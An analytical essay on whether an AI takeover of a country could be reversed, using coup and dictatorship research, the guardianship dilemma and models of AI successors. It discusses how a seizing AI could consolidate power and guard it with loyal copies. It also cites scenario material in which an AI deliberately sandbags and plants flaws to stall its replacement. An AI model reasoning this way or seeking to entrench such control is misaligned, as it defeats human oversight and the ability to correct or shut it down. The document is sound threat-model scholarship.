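# Whether the cost of guarding seized control keeps an AI takeover reversible

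## What has to be judged: seizure, control and reversal

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems take power away from humans. Most writing on the subject is about whether AI systems could seize great power. What a seizure would mean for humans has received less attention, as Bales observed in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024). Whether humans could later take the power back is part of this less-studied question.

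Suppose an AI system gains command of one country's data centres and armed drones. Copies of it run in the data centres, fly the drones and route freight, and they no longer obey the government. But other companies' AI systems still run on hardware abroad, neighbouring states still have their armies, and tens of millions of people still live in the country, some of whom know where its substations are. The dispute is over whether humans are likely to govern that country again, and how the odds change as the months pass.

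One side of the dispute argues that holding seized power takes constant effort. The system has to watch its own copies, keep pace with rival AIs, deter neighbours and prevent sabotage, and a lapse in any of these gives opponents an opening. In partial support, Bales argues that humans would probably retaliate against an AI that used force on them, and would use whatever AI systems they still controlled, which might narrow the gap in ability even if those systems were inferior. If several advanced systems were competing for power, humans could ally with some against others. An AI in that position would take on a substantial risk by using force, and that risk would continue after the takeover.

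The other side replies that human rulers fall because of weaknesses that a machine may not have. Rulers age and die, and they depend on officers who have their own ambitions and whose thoughts they cannot read. An AI might staff its army and police with systems whose loyalty it could verify. In the extreme case, it would become what Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman call a dominant institution, with uncontested military and economic power and any number of stably loyal AI agents. Dung, in *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, takes the outcome to be permanent. He argues that AI able to disempower humanity is possible by 2100, that competition will lead someone to build it, and that its makers may well fail to give it the right goals. Such a system, he argues, will try to disempower humanity because doing so is useful for a large range of wrong goals, and if it can and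 it tries, it will succeed. That last step is hard to fault if "can" already means "can do so permanently", but then the premise about capability includes the disputed claim that the AI could keep what it took.

### The terms

Seizure is the moment when one or more AI systems gain effective command over a state's or the world's main means of force and production. A challenger is any actor able to try to remove the holder of that control, which can include copies and successors of the AI, rival AIs, other states and resisting people. The guarding cost is what the holder must give up to keep challengers from removing it. Guarding uses resources, but checks on subordinates also slow the holder down, and allies usually want a share of the power.

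The hazard of removal is the chance per unit of time that the holder loses control, given that it still has control. Consolidation is the process by which the holder lowers that hazard. A made-up example shows why the pace of consolidation matters. Suppose a holder starts with a hazard of 10 per cent a year. If the hazard never changes, the holder has about a 35 per cent chance of lasting ten years and about half a per cent chance of lasting fifty. If the hazard halves every year, the chance that anyone ever removes the holder is only about 19 per cent, and most of that chance falls in the first two years.

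The point of no return is the time after which the chance that humans regain control stays below a stated threshold. Someone who sets the threshold at 1 per cent will usually name a later date than someone who sets it at 10 per cent, even if they agree on every fact. If the chance falls below the threshold during a crackdown but rises above it again when the holder of control goes to war with a rival, the crackdown was not the point of no return.

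### Contestable control and reversible control

If a rival company's AI broke into the data centres in the third year of the scenario, deleted the first system and took over its drones, anyone who predicted that the first system could not keep control would be right. But humans would not have regained control, because a different AI would now hold it.

The first AI's control was contestable, meaning that some challenger had a real chance of ending it, whoever would benefit. Control is reversible only if it has a real chance of returning to humans. To continue with the made-up figures, suppose that one removal in four puts humans back in charge. The 19 per cent chance of removal then gives humans a chance of just under 5 per cent of regaining control. Under the constant hazard, somebody almost certainly removes the holder eventually, but three times in four the beneficiary is not human. Each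 new holder would face a hazard of its own, so humans might still regain control after a later overthrow. Still, evidence that an AI's copies might turn on it, or that rival AIs might attack it, is primarily evidence that its control is contestable. How far it bears on reversibility depends on who would take control afterwards.

Humans might also regain some power without anyone removing the AI that holds control. Bales considers the possibility that an AI, particularly one with modest goals, would disempower people only while it needed their labour or feared their resistance, and would later leave them alone. Whether this counts as reversal depends partly on definition. Bales discusses a conception of domination, taken from the political philosopher Philip Pettit, that requires only the *ability* to control someone illegitimately, whether or not it is used. People whom the AI left alone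 but could subdue again at will would still be dominated in that sense. It seems better to reserve the word "reversal" for cases where humans could keep the power they regained.

### What humans would have to get back

Bales shows that an AI's gain in power and humanity's loss of it are separate events, by distinguishing two senses of power. Power-over is the ability to make others do what they otherwise would not, and when it is illegitimate, the person subject to it always loses. Power-to is the capacity to do a wide range of things, and one person can gain it without anyone else losing. A researcher who cures cancer, for example, may grow rich while everyone else grows healthier. The usual argument that AI systems would seek power, because power helps with almost any goal, is about power-to. Concluding that humans would be disempowered takes a further step. The AI might take resources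 that people need, for example, or it might want power over people so that they cannot shut it down or build a competitor. This second motive is the reason to expect the AI to guard its control.

Bales then distinguishes three ways in which humans could lose:

- Domination is subjection to illegitimate power-over.
- Incapacitation is the loss of people's capacity to build decent lives, including their ability to get food and shelter.
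- Disenfranchisement is humanity's loss of influence over the direction of civilisation.

Disenfranchisement, incapacitation and domination can occur separately. In one of Bales's cases, humans keep most of the Earth's resources and flourish there while AI systems build a civilisation across the rest of the galaxy, so humans are disenfranchised but not incapacitated. These conditions can also end at different times. If a coalition of states destroys the AI's drones and data centres, domination may end that day, but incapacitation could last for years if the same data centres ran the electricity grid. If a single general retakes the drones and rules as a dictator, disenfranchisement ends on Bales's definition because a human is once again shaping events, even though most people in the country might reasonably feel that they had recovered very little.

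Bales also argues that an AI has a reason to seek power over humans only if it is strong enough to get it but still weak enough to need human labour or fear human resistance. He calls this range the Goldilocks zone and is unsure that it exists. For Bales, an AI far above the zone weakens one argument for expecting disempowerment, since it would have little reason to control people. But such an AI could also make a takeover harder to reverse. It would have nothing to fear from humans and so would put no effort into guarding against them, and if it had taken the resources they live on, they would have no means of getting those back. Bales notes that an AI with insatiable goals might take these resources whether or not humans threatened it. Other AIs could remain dangerous to it throughout, which would leave its control contestable but hardly reversible.

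None of this makes takeover likely. Bales concludes that the radical forms of disempowerment follow only from very strong assumptions about what AI systems will want and be able to do, and that the existing arguments for those assumptions are speculative.

Bales's categories leave open what it means to be in control. A more recent paper, *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026), defines control as the ability to choose goals that are within reach but would not come about by themselves, and then to meet those goals dependably. On this definition, nobody controls the sunrise, because it happens anyway. To be in control, an actor must meet four requirements. It must be able to set and change its goals, and it must have a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. It needs requisite variety, the cyberneticists' term for enough capacity to counter whatever disturbs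 its plans. And the goals of its parts must agree well enough with its own.

Control in this sense is always relative to a particular actor and a particular level of goal. Chin and colleagues illustrate this with the *Titanic*. The crew could have lost four compartments to flooding and probably still reached New York, but flooding in a fifth lost them the ship. Some passengers lost their belongings and their schedule but kept their lives. Similarly, the AI in the scenario might command the drones and data centres while human judges still decided divorces and human shopkeepers still set prices. For the domains in which control matters most, Chin and colleagues point to earlier work by Chiodo and others on governments that hand over power in a crisis, which lists technology, politics, law, state finances, markets, science and morals. Someone assessing a takeover could ask whether humans lost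 each domain and whether they could regain it separately from the rest. Some domains matter more than others, since control of the courts means little if whoever holds the drones can ignore a verdict.

The four requirements apply to any actor that sets goals, which Chin and colleagues take to include sufficiently autonomous AI systems. An AI whose copies pursue goals of their own is therefore losing control by the same standard as a delivery company whose driver steals the truck. A holder may also have enough capacity for each threat alone but too little for all of them at once, as in the paper's example of a missile defence that can stop any one missile but not a thousand together. The cost of guarding can then be read as the resources needed to keep enough capacity for whatever the challengers do. Chin and colleagues also note that several parties can lose control at once, because it isn't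 a fixed quantity that passes from one to another. A war over the data centres might therefore end with the AI gone and no human authority able to govern.

The definition is so broad that Chin and colleagues count a missed train as a loss of control. The threshold for a takeover has to be much higher. A workable standard is that a takeover has been reversed when some human authority can again set and reliably achieve goals for the country's armed force, law and production, and can switch off or replace the AI systems involved.

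Official definitions of loss of control differ on whether it can be reversed. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) compares two of them. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI refers to humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The International AI Safety Report refers to systems outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". As Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues pointed out in *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), the European wording leaves room for recovery, while the International AI Safety Report's wording nearly excludes it. Anyone who adopts the second definition has largely assumed that a takeover is irreversible before examining who could challenge it.

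Stix and colleagues distinguish degrees of loss of control. They call an event bounded if it is difficult but possible to contain, perhaps at great cost, and strict if it is maximally severe and permanent, such as human extinction. A seizure that humans undid after ten years would presumably count as bounded. Their scheme is less useful for judging in advance whether a seizure will be bounded or strict. They placed twelve scenarios from the literature on axes of severity and persistence but measured both by economic impact, which makes it hard to tell a catastrophic but brief seizure from a lasting one. They also excluded human disempowerment because it was too uncertain.

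### The questions, and the evidence for answering them

A person judging a given scenario has five questions to answer, and the order matters because each answer feeds into the next.

1. Who can challenge the holder? In the scenario the candidates are its copies, the foreign AIs, the neighbouring states and the population, though some of them may turn out to have no usable means.
2. How likely is each challenger to succeed, and over what period?
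3. Who benefits if it does? A win for a foreign AI and a win for a human government lower the holder's prospects equally and humanity's very differently.
4. What does guarding against these challengers cost, and can the holder afford it without giving up speed or sharing power?
5. How fast does the hazard of removal fall as the holder consolidates?

No AI has seized control of a state, so the evidence on all five is indirect. It includes scenarios, small incidents and philosophical arguments like those of Bales and Dung. Chin and colleagues cite an incident from December 2025, when an AI coding agent inadvertently deleted and rewrote a software environment at Amazon's cloud business, causing an outage of more than 13 hours. People regained control within a day, but the agent was not trying to keep it. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026)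 treats this difference as fundamental, on the ground that a system that actively resists correction is qualitatively harder to recover from than one that is merely unpredictable. Quick recoveries from accidents are therefore weak evidence about a seizure. The only long record of power holders resisting removal comes from human coups and dictatorships, and it applies to AI only by analogy.

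## Starting from the record of coups and dictatorships

### What the coup counts measure

A coup is the nearest human equivalent of an AI seizure, because people already inside the state turn its own forces against the government. Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, merged 14 earlier lists of coups and checked the doubtful entries against press reports. They kept only illegal and overt attempts by soldiers or other members of the state elite to unseat a chief executive. That left 457 attempts in 94 countries, and 227 of the attempts (49.7 per cent) succeeded. The success rate was similar in most regions, from 46 per cent in the Middle East to 56 per cent in Asia. Europe's rate was 33 per cent, but it had only 12 attempts.

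Success here means that the plotters seized power and held it for at least seven days. Powell and Thyne call this threshold "somewhat arbitrary", but they preferred it to asking whether the plotters installed the government they wanted, because outsiders can rarely know what plotters wanted. The Soviet plotters of 1991 don't count as successful, because they deposed Mikhail Gorbachev for only three days. But a group that fell on the eighth day would count, as does Hafez al-Asad, who took power in Syria in 1970 and was still ruling nearly thirty years later. The figure of one half is therefore evidence about seizing power but almost no evidence about keeping it, so it doesn't imply that an AI has even odds of holding on to a country.

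The success rate also covers only coups that people chose to attempt. Plotters who expect to fail mostly don't try, and *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, a dissertation on coups, found that the expected chance of success affects whether people attempt one. A ruler so secure that nobody moves against him doesn't appear in the success rate. The hazard of removal is the frequency of attempts multiplied by their chance of success. If half of attempts succeed, one attempt every ten years gives a hazard of about 5 per cent a year, and one every fifty years gives about 1 per cent.

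### How autocrats lose power

Data on rulers are more useful here than data on attempts. Svolik, in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), examined 316 authoritarian leaders who held office at some point between 1946 and 2008 and lost it by nonconstitutional means. He left out those who died naturally, lost elections or handed power to an heir. For 303 of the leaders he could establish what had happened:

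- Regime insiders removed 205 (68 per cent).
- Popular uprisings removed 32 (11 per cent).
- Public pressure to democratise led 30 to step down (10 per cent).
- Assassins killed 20 (7 per cent).
- Foreign intervention removed 16 (5 per cent).

Insiders remain the largest group even if we exclude leaders who lasted less than a year. Svolik calls any removal by insiders a coup, whether or not soldiers took part, so his count includes Leonid Brezhnev's replacement of Nikita Khrushchev in 1964.

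The insiders in all 205 cases were human, so a human ruled the country before and after. An AI's insiders would mostly be other AI systems, so these cases, about two thirds of Svolik's total, bear mainly on whether an AI's control would be contestable. The cases in which people outside the regime prevailed, through uprisings, pressure to democratise or foreign intervention, are a better analogy for humans regaining control. They make up 78 of the 303 cases, or about a quarter.

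### Whether the danger falls with time

Svolik's theory gives a reason to expect some rulers to become safer. A dictator rarely has enough resources to rule alone, so he governs with allies, and no court can enforce the bargain between them. The allies' only real protection is their threat to overthrow him. If he takes a little more power than they agreed, they must decide whether to risk a rebellion that could fail, and sometimes they don't rebel. After he has done this several times, he may be too strong for them to remove.

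Svolik distinguishes contested autocrats, whose allies can still threaten them, from established autocrats, whose allies no longer can. He expects few rulers to become established, but those who do tend to rule for a long time and lose power for reasons unrelated to their allies. Joseph Stalin died of a stroke, a popular uprising brought down Muammar Qaddafi, and a foreign occupier removed Saddam Hussein. Established rulers face almost no risk from insiders, but their risk of being removed by foreign armies or popular uprisings need not fall at all.

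How rulers get that far is less clear. Secrecy is important in Svolik's account, because allies who can't see what the dictator is doing can't punish him in time. Timoneda objects that many of the moves involved, such as appointing loyalists or creating paramilitary units, are easy for the elites they threaten to notice. If so, the allies often know what is happening and still fail to stop it.

There is also evidence against the assumption that each year in power makes a ruler's next one safer. *The Myth of Coup-proofing*, which covers the Middle East and North Africa from 1950 to 2013, finds that the number of coups declined over the period, but the risk that an incumbent would fall to one stayed high even for rulers who had held power for a long time. This evidence comes from a single region, where rulers took unusual care to prevent coups.

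Even a clear fall in the average hazard could mean either that individual rulers become safer over time or that the most vulnerable ones lose power early. Suppose that half of all new rulers face a constant hazard of 40 per cent a year and the other half a constant 5 per cent. The average hazard is 22.5 per cent in the first year. After five years most of the vulnerable rulers have gone, and the average among the survivors is about 8 per cent, even though no individual ruler has become safer.

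The estimate of the point of no return depends on which explanation is right. If holders consolidate, human resistance is much more likely to work early than late. If sorting is the only cause, a holder that survives five years was probably hard to remove from the start, and early resistance would have had little chance. An AI takeover might happen only once, so nobody could average over many cases to find out which kind of holder it was.

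The early period has been dangerous in some countries. Quinlivan (1999) recounts in *Coup-Proofing* that Syria had fifteen successful coups between 1949 and 1970, three of them in 1949. But Koga argues in *Domestic Political Institutions, Leadership Survival and Conflicts in Dictatorships* that a coup, whether it succeeds or fails, temporarily makes it harder for elites to coordinate against the dictator, which gives him an opportunity to consolidate power. Koga tested this with data on military purges under 438 dictators in 110 countries and found strong support.

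These findings are compatible if the opportunity is brief and some rulers fail to use it. But Koga's data begin in 1969, so they miss most of the years when Syria's governments were falling. Neither source gives a general rate of repeat coups for forecasting. It is also unclear how long an AI's challengers would stay disorganised after a seizure. Human plotters presumably need time to find out whom they can still trust, and AI systems might need much less.

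### Coup-proofing and what it costs

After 1970, Syria had one ruler for decades. Quinlivan attributes such stability largely to coup-proofing, which he defines as the actions a regime takes to prevent a military coup. A coup works when a small group inside the state uses its position to take over the rest, so coup-proofing aims to make this hard for any small group.

Quinlivan found similar arrangements in Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria. The rulers filled the most sensitive posts with relatives or members of their own tribe or sect. They kept a second armed force to counterbalance the regular army. Several security agencies with overlapping duties watched the army and one another, and each reported separately to the leadership. The regimes also encouraged professional skill in the regular army, and they funded all these measures.

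The Syrian and Iraqi regimes had few people they could trust. The Alawites, the religious minority on which the Syrian regime relied, made up 12 per cent of the population. Quinlivan calculates that if every Alawite man aged 20 to 39 had joined the security forces, there would have been 13.7 of them for every 1,000 Syrians. Ordinary policing in the United States takes slightly more than 2 officers per 1,000 people, but keeping order by force during a conflict can take as many as 20, as it did in Northern Ireland. Saddam Hussein's own tribe was about 0.1 per cent of Iraq's population. A ruler who wants a large army must therefore arm many people outside the group he trusts most. An AI that could copy a loyal subordinate would not have this shortage, as long as the copies stayed loyal.

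Researchers disagree about how well coup-proofing works. Powell (2017) cites several studies in which it reduced the likelihood of coups. *The Myth of Coup-proofing* concludes only that sophisticated coup-proofing ends runs of repeated coups and gives rulers more time, but leaves their general risk high. Quinlivan's three regimes can't settle the matter because he studied them because they had survived, and rulers elsewhere may have tried the same methods and fallen anyway. Still, the change in Syria is hard to dismiss, since the same country went from fifteen successful coups in about two decades to none in the next three.

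The political scientist Erica De Bruin has studied counterbalancing, a form of coup-proofing in which rulers use presidential guards, militarised police and other forces outside the military's command to offset the regular army. According to Duck of Minerva's *6+1 Questions about How to Prevent Coups D'état*, which discusses her work, coups are less likely to succeed against rulers who do this, though it may have downsides. One is that officers who see a new force growing have a reason to strike before it is ready, so counterbalancing can provoke a coup attempt even while it lowers the chance of success. A holder of seized control that starts guarding itself more heavily could therefore face a higher risk at first and a lower one later.

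The political scientist Caitlin Talmadge has argued that organising an army to prevent coups also makes it fight less well. Quinlivan reports the same of Iraq and Syria, whose regimes diverted resources to their own protection and accepted serious limits on what their armies could do. But he found these regimes surprisingly resilient after defeat. When Saddam Hussein lost the Gulf War in 1991, many observers expected his officers to overthrow him, but they had not done so by 1999.

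Coup-proofing can also expose a ruler to rebellion. Powell argues that the problem is worst when the leader faces a serious threat of a coup and is reluctant to send his most trusted forces away from the capital. This leaves the provinces less protected and gives insurgents a better chance there. For an AI that has seized control, this shift in risk from insiders to outsiders could matter more than the total risk, because human challengers are more likely to be outside its forces than inside them.

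### The guardianship dilemma

Behind coup-proofing lies an old problem, which political scientists call the guardianship dilemma:

1. A ruler has enemies, at home or abroad, whom she cannot defeat alone.
2. She therefore needs an armed force that is strong enough to defeat them.
3. A force that strong may also be able to overthrow her.
4. If she weakens the force to protect herself from it, her other enemies become more dangerous.

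McMahon and Slantchev (2015), in *The Guardianship Dilemma*, argue that strong enough outside enemies deter a coup, because a general who overthrows the ruler inherits them. They therefore reject the usual conclusion that rulers are most likely to face a coup when outside threats are gravest. That conclusion rests on the fact that rulers have to arm their guards most heavily at such times.

In their model, the ruler's own defences have a strength of 1. The general's army has a strength of *x*, which is his competence multiplied by his resources. If he attempts a coup, it succeeds with probability *x*/(*x* + 1). A general who has stayed loyal or won his coup must then fight an outside threat of size *T*, which he defeats with probability *x*/(*x* + *T*). Ruling is worth 1 to him, serving the ruler is worth *b*, and defeat is worth nothing. The coup itself costs him *c*, whether or not it works.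 He stays loyal if

*T* ≥ (*x*/*c*) × [*x*/(*x* + 1) − (*b* + *c*)].

Take a general with an army four times as strong as the ruler's own defences, so that a coup has an 80 per cent chance of success. Let service be worth 0.4 and a coup cost 0.2. The formula then gives a threshold of 4, and his choices look like this:

| Size of the outside threat | Chance that he defeats it | Value of loyalty | Value of a coup |
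|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 50% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 12 | 25% | 0.10 | 0.00 |

With no outside threat, he does better by attempting a coup. At a threat of 4 he is indifferent, and above that he does better by staying loyal. The threat shrinks the value of ruling and the value of serving in the same proportion but leaves the cost of the coup unchanged, so above 4 he stands to gain less from the coup than it costs him.

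McMahon and Slantchev show that a ruler who knows how large the threat is can always keep the general loyal. She picks him from a group that does well under her regime and, if necessary, gives him fewer resources than the threat calls for. No coups occur in this version of the model, but the army is sometimes too weak for its task.

Coups return when the general knows the size of the threat and the ruler does not. If the ruler thinks the threat is probably small, she gives the general only enough to meet a small one. He stays loyal, but the army is badly underequipped if the threat turns out to be large. If she thinks the threat is probably large, she gives him more, though fear of a coup may still make her hold something back. If the threat then turns out to be small, he attempts a coup. McMahon and Slantchev conclude that the risk of disloyalty comes from uncertainty about threats and would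 shrink if the ruler knew as much as her generals.

Some evidence supports the effect of outside threats. McMahon and Slantchev cite a study by Piplani and Talmadge which found that coups are less likely when a country is at war, and another which found the same for international crises. This pattern fits the model but could have other explanations. For example, armies at the front are far from the presidential palace, and rulers who fear a coup may avoid wars.

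The model also bears on how coup-proofing weakens an army. Scholars have often argued that dictators appoint loyal but incompetent officers. McMahon and Slantchev reply that a ruler should appoint the ablest general available and limit the resources he commands, because resources cost her something and competence does not. If they are right, a secure ruler's forces may be small for their task without being badly led.

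The general in this model can attack the ruler or defend her. In *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma*, Paine adds a third option, which is to stand aside and let a popular uprising or a rebellion succeed. For example, Svolik recounts that the Romanian army refused in 1989 to keep using force against protesters, and that Nicolae Ceaușescu fell within days. Paine argues that dictators fear competent armies mainly because such armies often survive a change of regime intact and so have little reason to save the ruler.

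This could work differently for an AI's guards. If they were AI systems that humans would shut down after regaining control, they would have a strong reason to fight humans, but they might have less reason to fight a rival AI that offered to keep them running. By Paine's logic, they would be more likely to stand aside for another AI than for humans, so a rival AI could contest control but the takeover would not be much more reversible.

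Some regimes seem to escape the dilemma by sharing power. Meng and Paine, in *Power Sharing and Authoritarian Stability*, observe that regimes founded in rebellion are typically very durable. Rebel leaders have to delegate to their commanders to win battles, and this shared history makes later promises to share power believable. A group of AI systems that had seized power together might be stable for a similar reason, though no single system would have full control.

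In the guardianship model, an AI holder that could see everything its subordinates saw would close the gap in information that produces coups. But a dominant institution that had defeated every outside enemy would also have lost the pressure that keeps guards loyal, which would put its guards in the top row of the table. It might then need fewer guards, as long as it had little to fear from the human population. Dangerous rivals abroad would threaten a holder but also give its subordinates a reason to stay loyal, so the hazards from different challengers aren't independent and can't simply be added together.

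### Which causes of removal would carry over to an AI

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and Lock-in*, ask why governments have not lasted and which of the reasons would still apply once AI could do any task as well and as cheaply as a human. The reasons they list are foreign intervention, ageing and death, technological or social changes that favour new values, and internal rebellion. They divide rebellions into those that essential supporters launch or permit and those that succeed despite their resistance. They conclude that past instability is not strong evidence that stability will be impossible in future.

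The table applies the same test to the causes of removal that appear in the human record.

| Cause of removal | What it depends on in human regimes | What would remain for an AI holder |
|---|---|---|
| Coup by insiders | Armed supporters with ambitions of their own | The same risk, if copies or subordinate systems came to want different things |
| Guards who stand aside | Guards who expect to outlast the ruler | The same risk with human guards, and with AI guards that a new holder would keep |
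| Secrecy among allies | People's inability to read one another's intentions | Less, if the holder could inspect its subordinates reliably |
| Ageing and death | A body that wears out | Almost nothing, if the holder kept copies in several places |
| Succession | A new leader with different views | A similar risk whenever the holder built or became a more capable system |
| Assassination | A single person whom someone can kill | Little, unless attackers could reach every copy |
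| Foreign intervention | Other states with usable armies | The full risk, until the holder controlled or outmatched everyone else |
| Uprising against loyal guards | Numbers, and the regime's need for people's work | Some risk, while the holder needed human labour or had exposed infrastructure |
| Technological or social change | New methods that favour other groups or values | The full risk, until one holder was far ahead or technology stopped changing |

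Ageing is the clearest difference between a human ruler and an AI, but it may not be a large one. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg indicating that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. They also cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who argues that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. These claims are compatible, because a new leader can change a regime's aims without ending it. An AI that replaced itself with a more capable version would risk a similar change of aims each time. A successor with different goals could be better or worse for humans, and both the old system and the humans might be unable to tell which in advance.

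The largest item is the insider coup, and here the argument for AI stability assumes that a regime can have subordinates that share its goals. Finnveden and colleagues say that replacing a regime's human supporters with such AI systems would remove the risk from essential supporters, and they argue that designers can make these systems given enough time and investment. But they explicitly set aside whether stable institutions would be possible after an AI takeover. An AI that seized power against its makers' wishes would itself be a subordinate whose loyalty had failed. To be safe from its own subordinates, it would have to succeed where its makers had not. It might well do so, especially if it were more capable than they were and could take its time, but being a machine would not by itself make it safe from coups.

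Some causes of removal may also take new forms. An assassin cannot kill a system with copies in twenty data centres, but a flaw shared by all the copies could disable them all at once. AI subordinates might also coordinate a plot without the secret meetings that human plotters need, or any communication at all, if they reasoned alike and each expected the others to act. Neither has a counterpart in Svolik's data, so a list built only from human causes will be incomplete.

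The usual error is to apply a removal rate from human dictatorships to an AI unchanged. Suppose, for illustration, that human autocrats face a 10 per cent chance of irregular removal each year, and that the causes occur in Svolik's proportions. The average ruler then lasts ten years. Removing only foreign intervention raises the average to about ten and a half years, because something else usually removes the ruler first, which probably also explains Sandberg's low estimate for ageing. Removing only insider coups raises it to about 31 years. If foreign intervention is the only cause left, the average is nearly 190 years.

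Estimates for an AI could differ by almost as much, depending on which causes the forecaster thinks would carry over. Even these figures assume that the remaining hazards stay the same when the others disappear, which the guardianship model gives reason to doubt. It would be just as careless to set the insider share to zero because an AI has no officer corps. Forecasters need to estimate that share from evidence about how AI subordinates behave, and the rest by assessing each outside challenger separately.

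## Judging the threat from the AI's own copies and successors

An AI that ruled a country through copies of itself would be arming all of them, and it would face the guardianship dilemma unless it could rely on them to share its goals. The copies would start out identical, unlike the officers of any human army, and much of the case for a stable AI regime rests on that advantage. But the advantage might fade once the copies had spent a few years doing different jobs, and it might not extend to the more capable systems the AI would want to build next.

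### How identical copies could come to disagree

Storing a goal without errors is the easy part. Suppose three computers hold the same data, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of corrupting a given bit. Taking the majority value gives the wrong bit only about three times in a million, and adding more computers reduces the rate further. Finnveden and colleagues point out that error-correcting codes achieve the same reliability with much less extra storage, so a regime could keep an exact record of its goals for as long as it liked.

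They also acknowledge that error correction catches only mistakes in storing and processing data, not changes that come from processing the data correctly. A copy that runs the power grid learns different facts and habits from one that commands drones on the border. If an AI's goals are mixed up with the rest of its thinking, as human goals seem to be, this learning may change its goals too. Goals also depend on concepts, so a system whose goal is to protect "the country" could start behaving differently after revising its idea of what a country is. Finnveden and colleagues think this kind of drift could be exceptionally rare, but say it is hard to be confident of that.

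Copies could also come into conflict without any drift, because some goals refer to whoever has them. Two copies with identical code can share the goal of keeping the grid running, but if each wants to keep itself running, they want different things. Finnveden and colleagues raise this problem for digital emulations of human brains, since each copy of a person would pursue its own happiness. It would apply equally to an AI whose training had made it want to survive. If such an AI had to shut down a tenth of its copies to free some hardware, all the copies on the list would have a reason to resist at the same time.

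A more capable successor is a harder case than a copy because the AI would have to design or train the new system to share its goals. This is the alignment problem, which the AI's own makers had presumably failed to solve.

### Gans's model of an AI that cannot trust its successor

The economist Joshua Gans used this difficulty to argue that a superintelligent AI might choose never to seize power. *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (Gans, 2018) starts from a standard example, an AI that wants only to make paperclips and takes over the world's resources to make more of them. Gans places this AI in a "jungle" economy, a model in which anyone can take everything from anyone weaker without using up any resources, and nobody can gain strength by forming a coalition.

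Humans in the model have strengths between 0 and 1, and the paperclip AI starts at 0. It can raise its strength to *y* at a cost of *c*(*y*). If *R*(*y*) stands for everything that people weaker than *y* own, the AI ends up with

*R*(*y*) − *c*(*y*).

The AI should therefore keep getting stronger as long as the next person it could overpower owns more than the extra strength would cost. If this is true for every person up to the strongest, the AI takes everything. The argument up to this point is the usual one for catastrophe.

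Gans then adds two assumptions about how AI systems improve:

1. An AI can improve itself only by employing other AIs that have specialised goals.
2. Gaining power requires an AI that specialises in gaining power.

Under these assumptions, the paperclip AI can become stronger only by switching on a second AI that wants power, has no interest in paperclips and will soon be stronger than its maker. In the jungle, the second AI can take all the paperclip AI's resources. The paperclip AI foresees that it would then make no paperclips, whereas now it can make some, so it leaves the second AI switched off.

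The AI will still switch on AIs that specialise in research, because they have no strength and it can withhold resources from them. A research AI won't build a power-seeking AI either, for the same reason that its maker won't. Gans concludes that such AIs would obtain resources only by voluntary trade, and that humans would be no worse off for their existence.

One objection is that the paperclip AI could give its specialist a more convenient goal, such as gathering power and then handing over what it gained. Gans replies that the specialist could never be certain its job was done. Switching itself off would be irreversible, so if it saw any chance that its maker still needed it, it would stay on and keep accumulating power, using resources its maker wanted for paperclips. This reply is convincing only if a superintelligent AI specifies goals about as badly as humans do.

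The result also depends on the AI's architecture. Gans considers an integrated AI, which can improve itself without switching on a separate system and can commit its improved self to its original goals. It has no untrustworthy specialist to worry about, and in the model it again takes everything. Gans says his paper cannot settle whether AI systems will be able to do both, so the assurance he offers depends on an open technical question.

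Even for AIs that do need successors, the result is less robust than it looks, because Gans treats betrayal as certain. If the successor might instead be loyal, and a disloyal one would leave its maker with nothing, then whether building it is worthwhile depends on the chance of loyalty. The table shows how high that chance would have to be, using invented values for what the maker cares about.

| Situation of the maker | Expected value without a successor | Value with a loyal successor | Chance of loyalty needed |
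|---|---|---|---|
| It has seized nothing | 100 | 1,000 | 10% |
| It rules a country and has no rivals | 1,000 | 1,200 | 83% |
| It rules a country, but has a 50% chance of losing everything to a rival that a loyal successor would defeat | 500 | 1,200 | 42% |

An AI with little to lose might gamble on a successor it mostly distrusts. Once it rules a country, it has much more to lose and should be more careful. A dangerous rival reduces the value of waiting, which makes it less careful again. In McMahon and Slantchev's model of human rulers, outside enemies make generals more loyal, but for an AI ruler they are a reason to create subordinates it has less reason to trust.

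Gans's argument is about whether an AI would seize power. If one has already done so, some part of the argument must have failed. The AI may have improved itself directly or learned how to build a loyal specialist, and in either case its next successor is probably less of a threat to it. Or humans may have given it power, for instance by putting it in charge of their drones. It could then rule a country without having solved the control problem, and its first major upgrade would be dangerous to it. Someone judging a scenario should therefore look at how the AI became powerful.

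Gans's model is little help in judging the threat from ordinary copies because it rules out coalitions. It therefore excludes the possibility that many weaker subordinates combine against a stronger ruler, which is how most palace coups work.

### Whether Agent-4 would build Agent-5

AI 2027, a scenario that a group of forecasters published in April 2025, includes the kind of handover that Gans's AI would refuse. In one of its endings, a system called Agent-4 has taken over most of the research at a fictional American company. It spends about a month designing its replacement, Agent-5, whose single goal is to "make the world safe for Agent-4".

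Gatlen, in a response to the scenario, doubts that Agent-4 would be so willing, because it would be the most powerful model in existence and would be making itself obsolete. He argues that it would probably sandbag (deliberately work below its ability) unless it was confident of Agent-5's goals. It might write slightly worse code, or let a flaw into the new system so that it could raise the alarm and propose more safety research. It would stop stalling when outside pressure forced it to, for example if a Chinese rival was about to build something better.

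Gatlen gives probabilities for this, which he says are intuitive. He puts the chance that Agent-4 could align Agent-5 well enough in a month at 7.4 per cent, and the chance that it would believe it had at 21.3 per cent. If it did not believe so, he gives a 58.2 per cent chance that its stalling would cause a delay of at least three months. Multiplying this by the 78.7 per cent chance of disbelief gives an overall chance of about 46 per cent. The decimal places mean little, but a roughly even chance of such a delay would matter in a scenario where events move by the month.

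The gap between the first two figures matters as much as the delay, because it implies at least a 14 per cent chance that Agent-4 would go ahead in the false belief that Agent-5 was loyal. Agent-4 would then lose power to its own creation, and humans would gain nothing unless Agent-5's goals happened to suit them better than Agent-4's.

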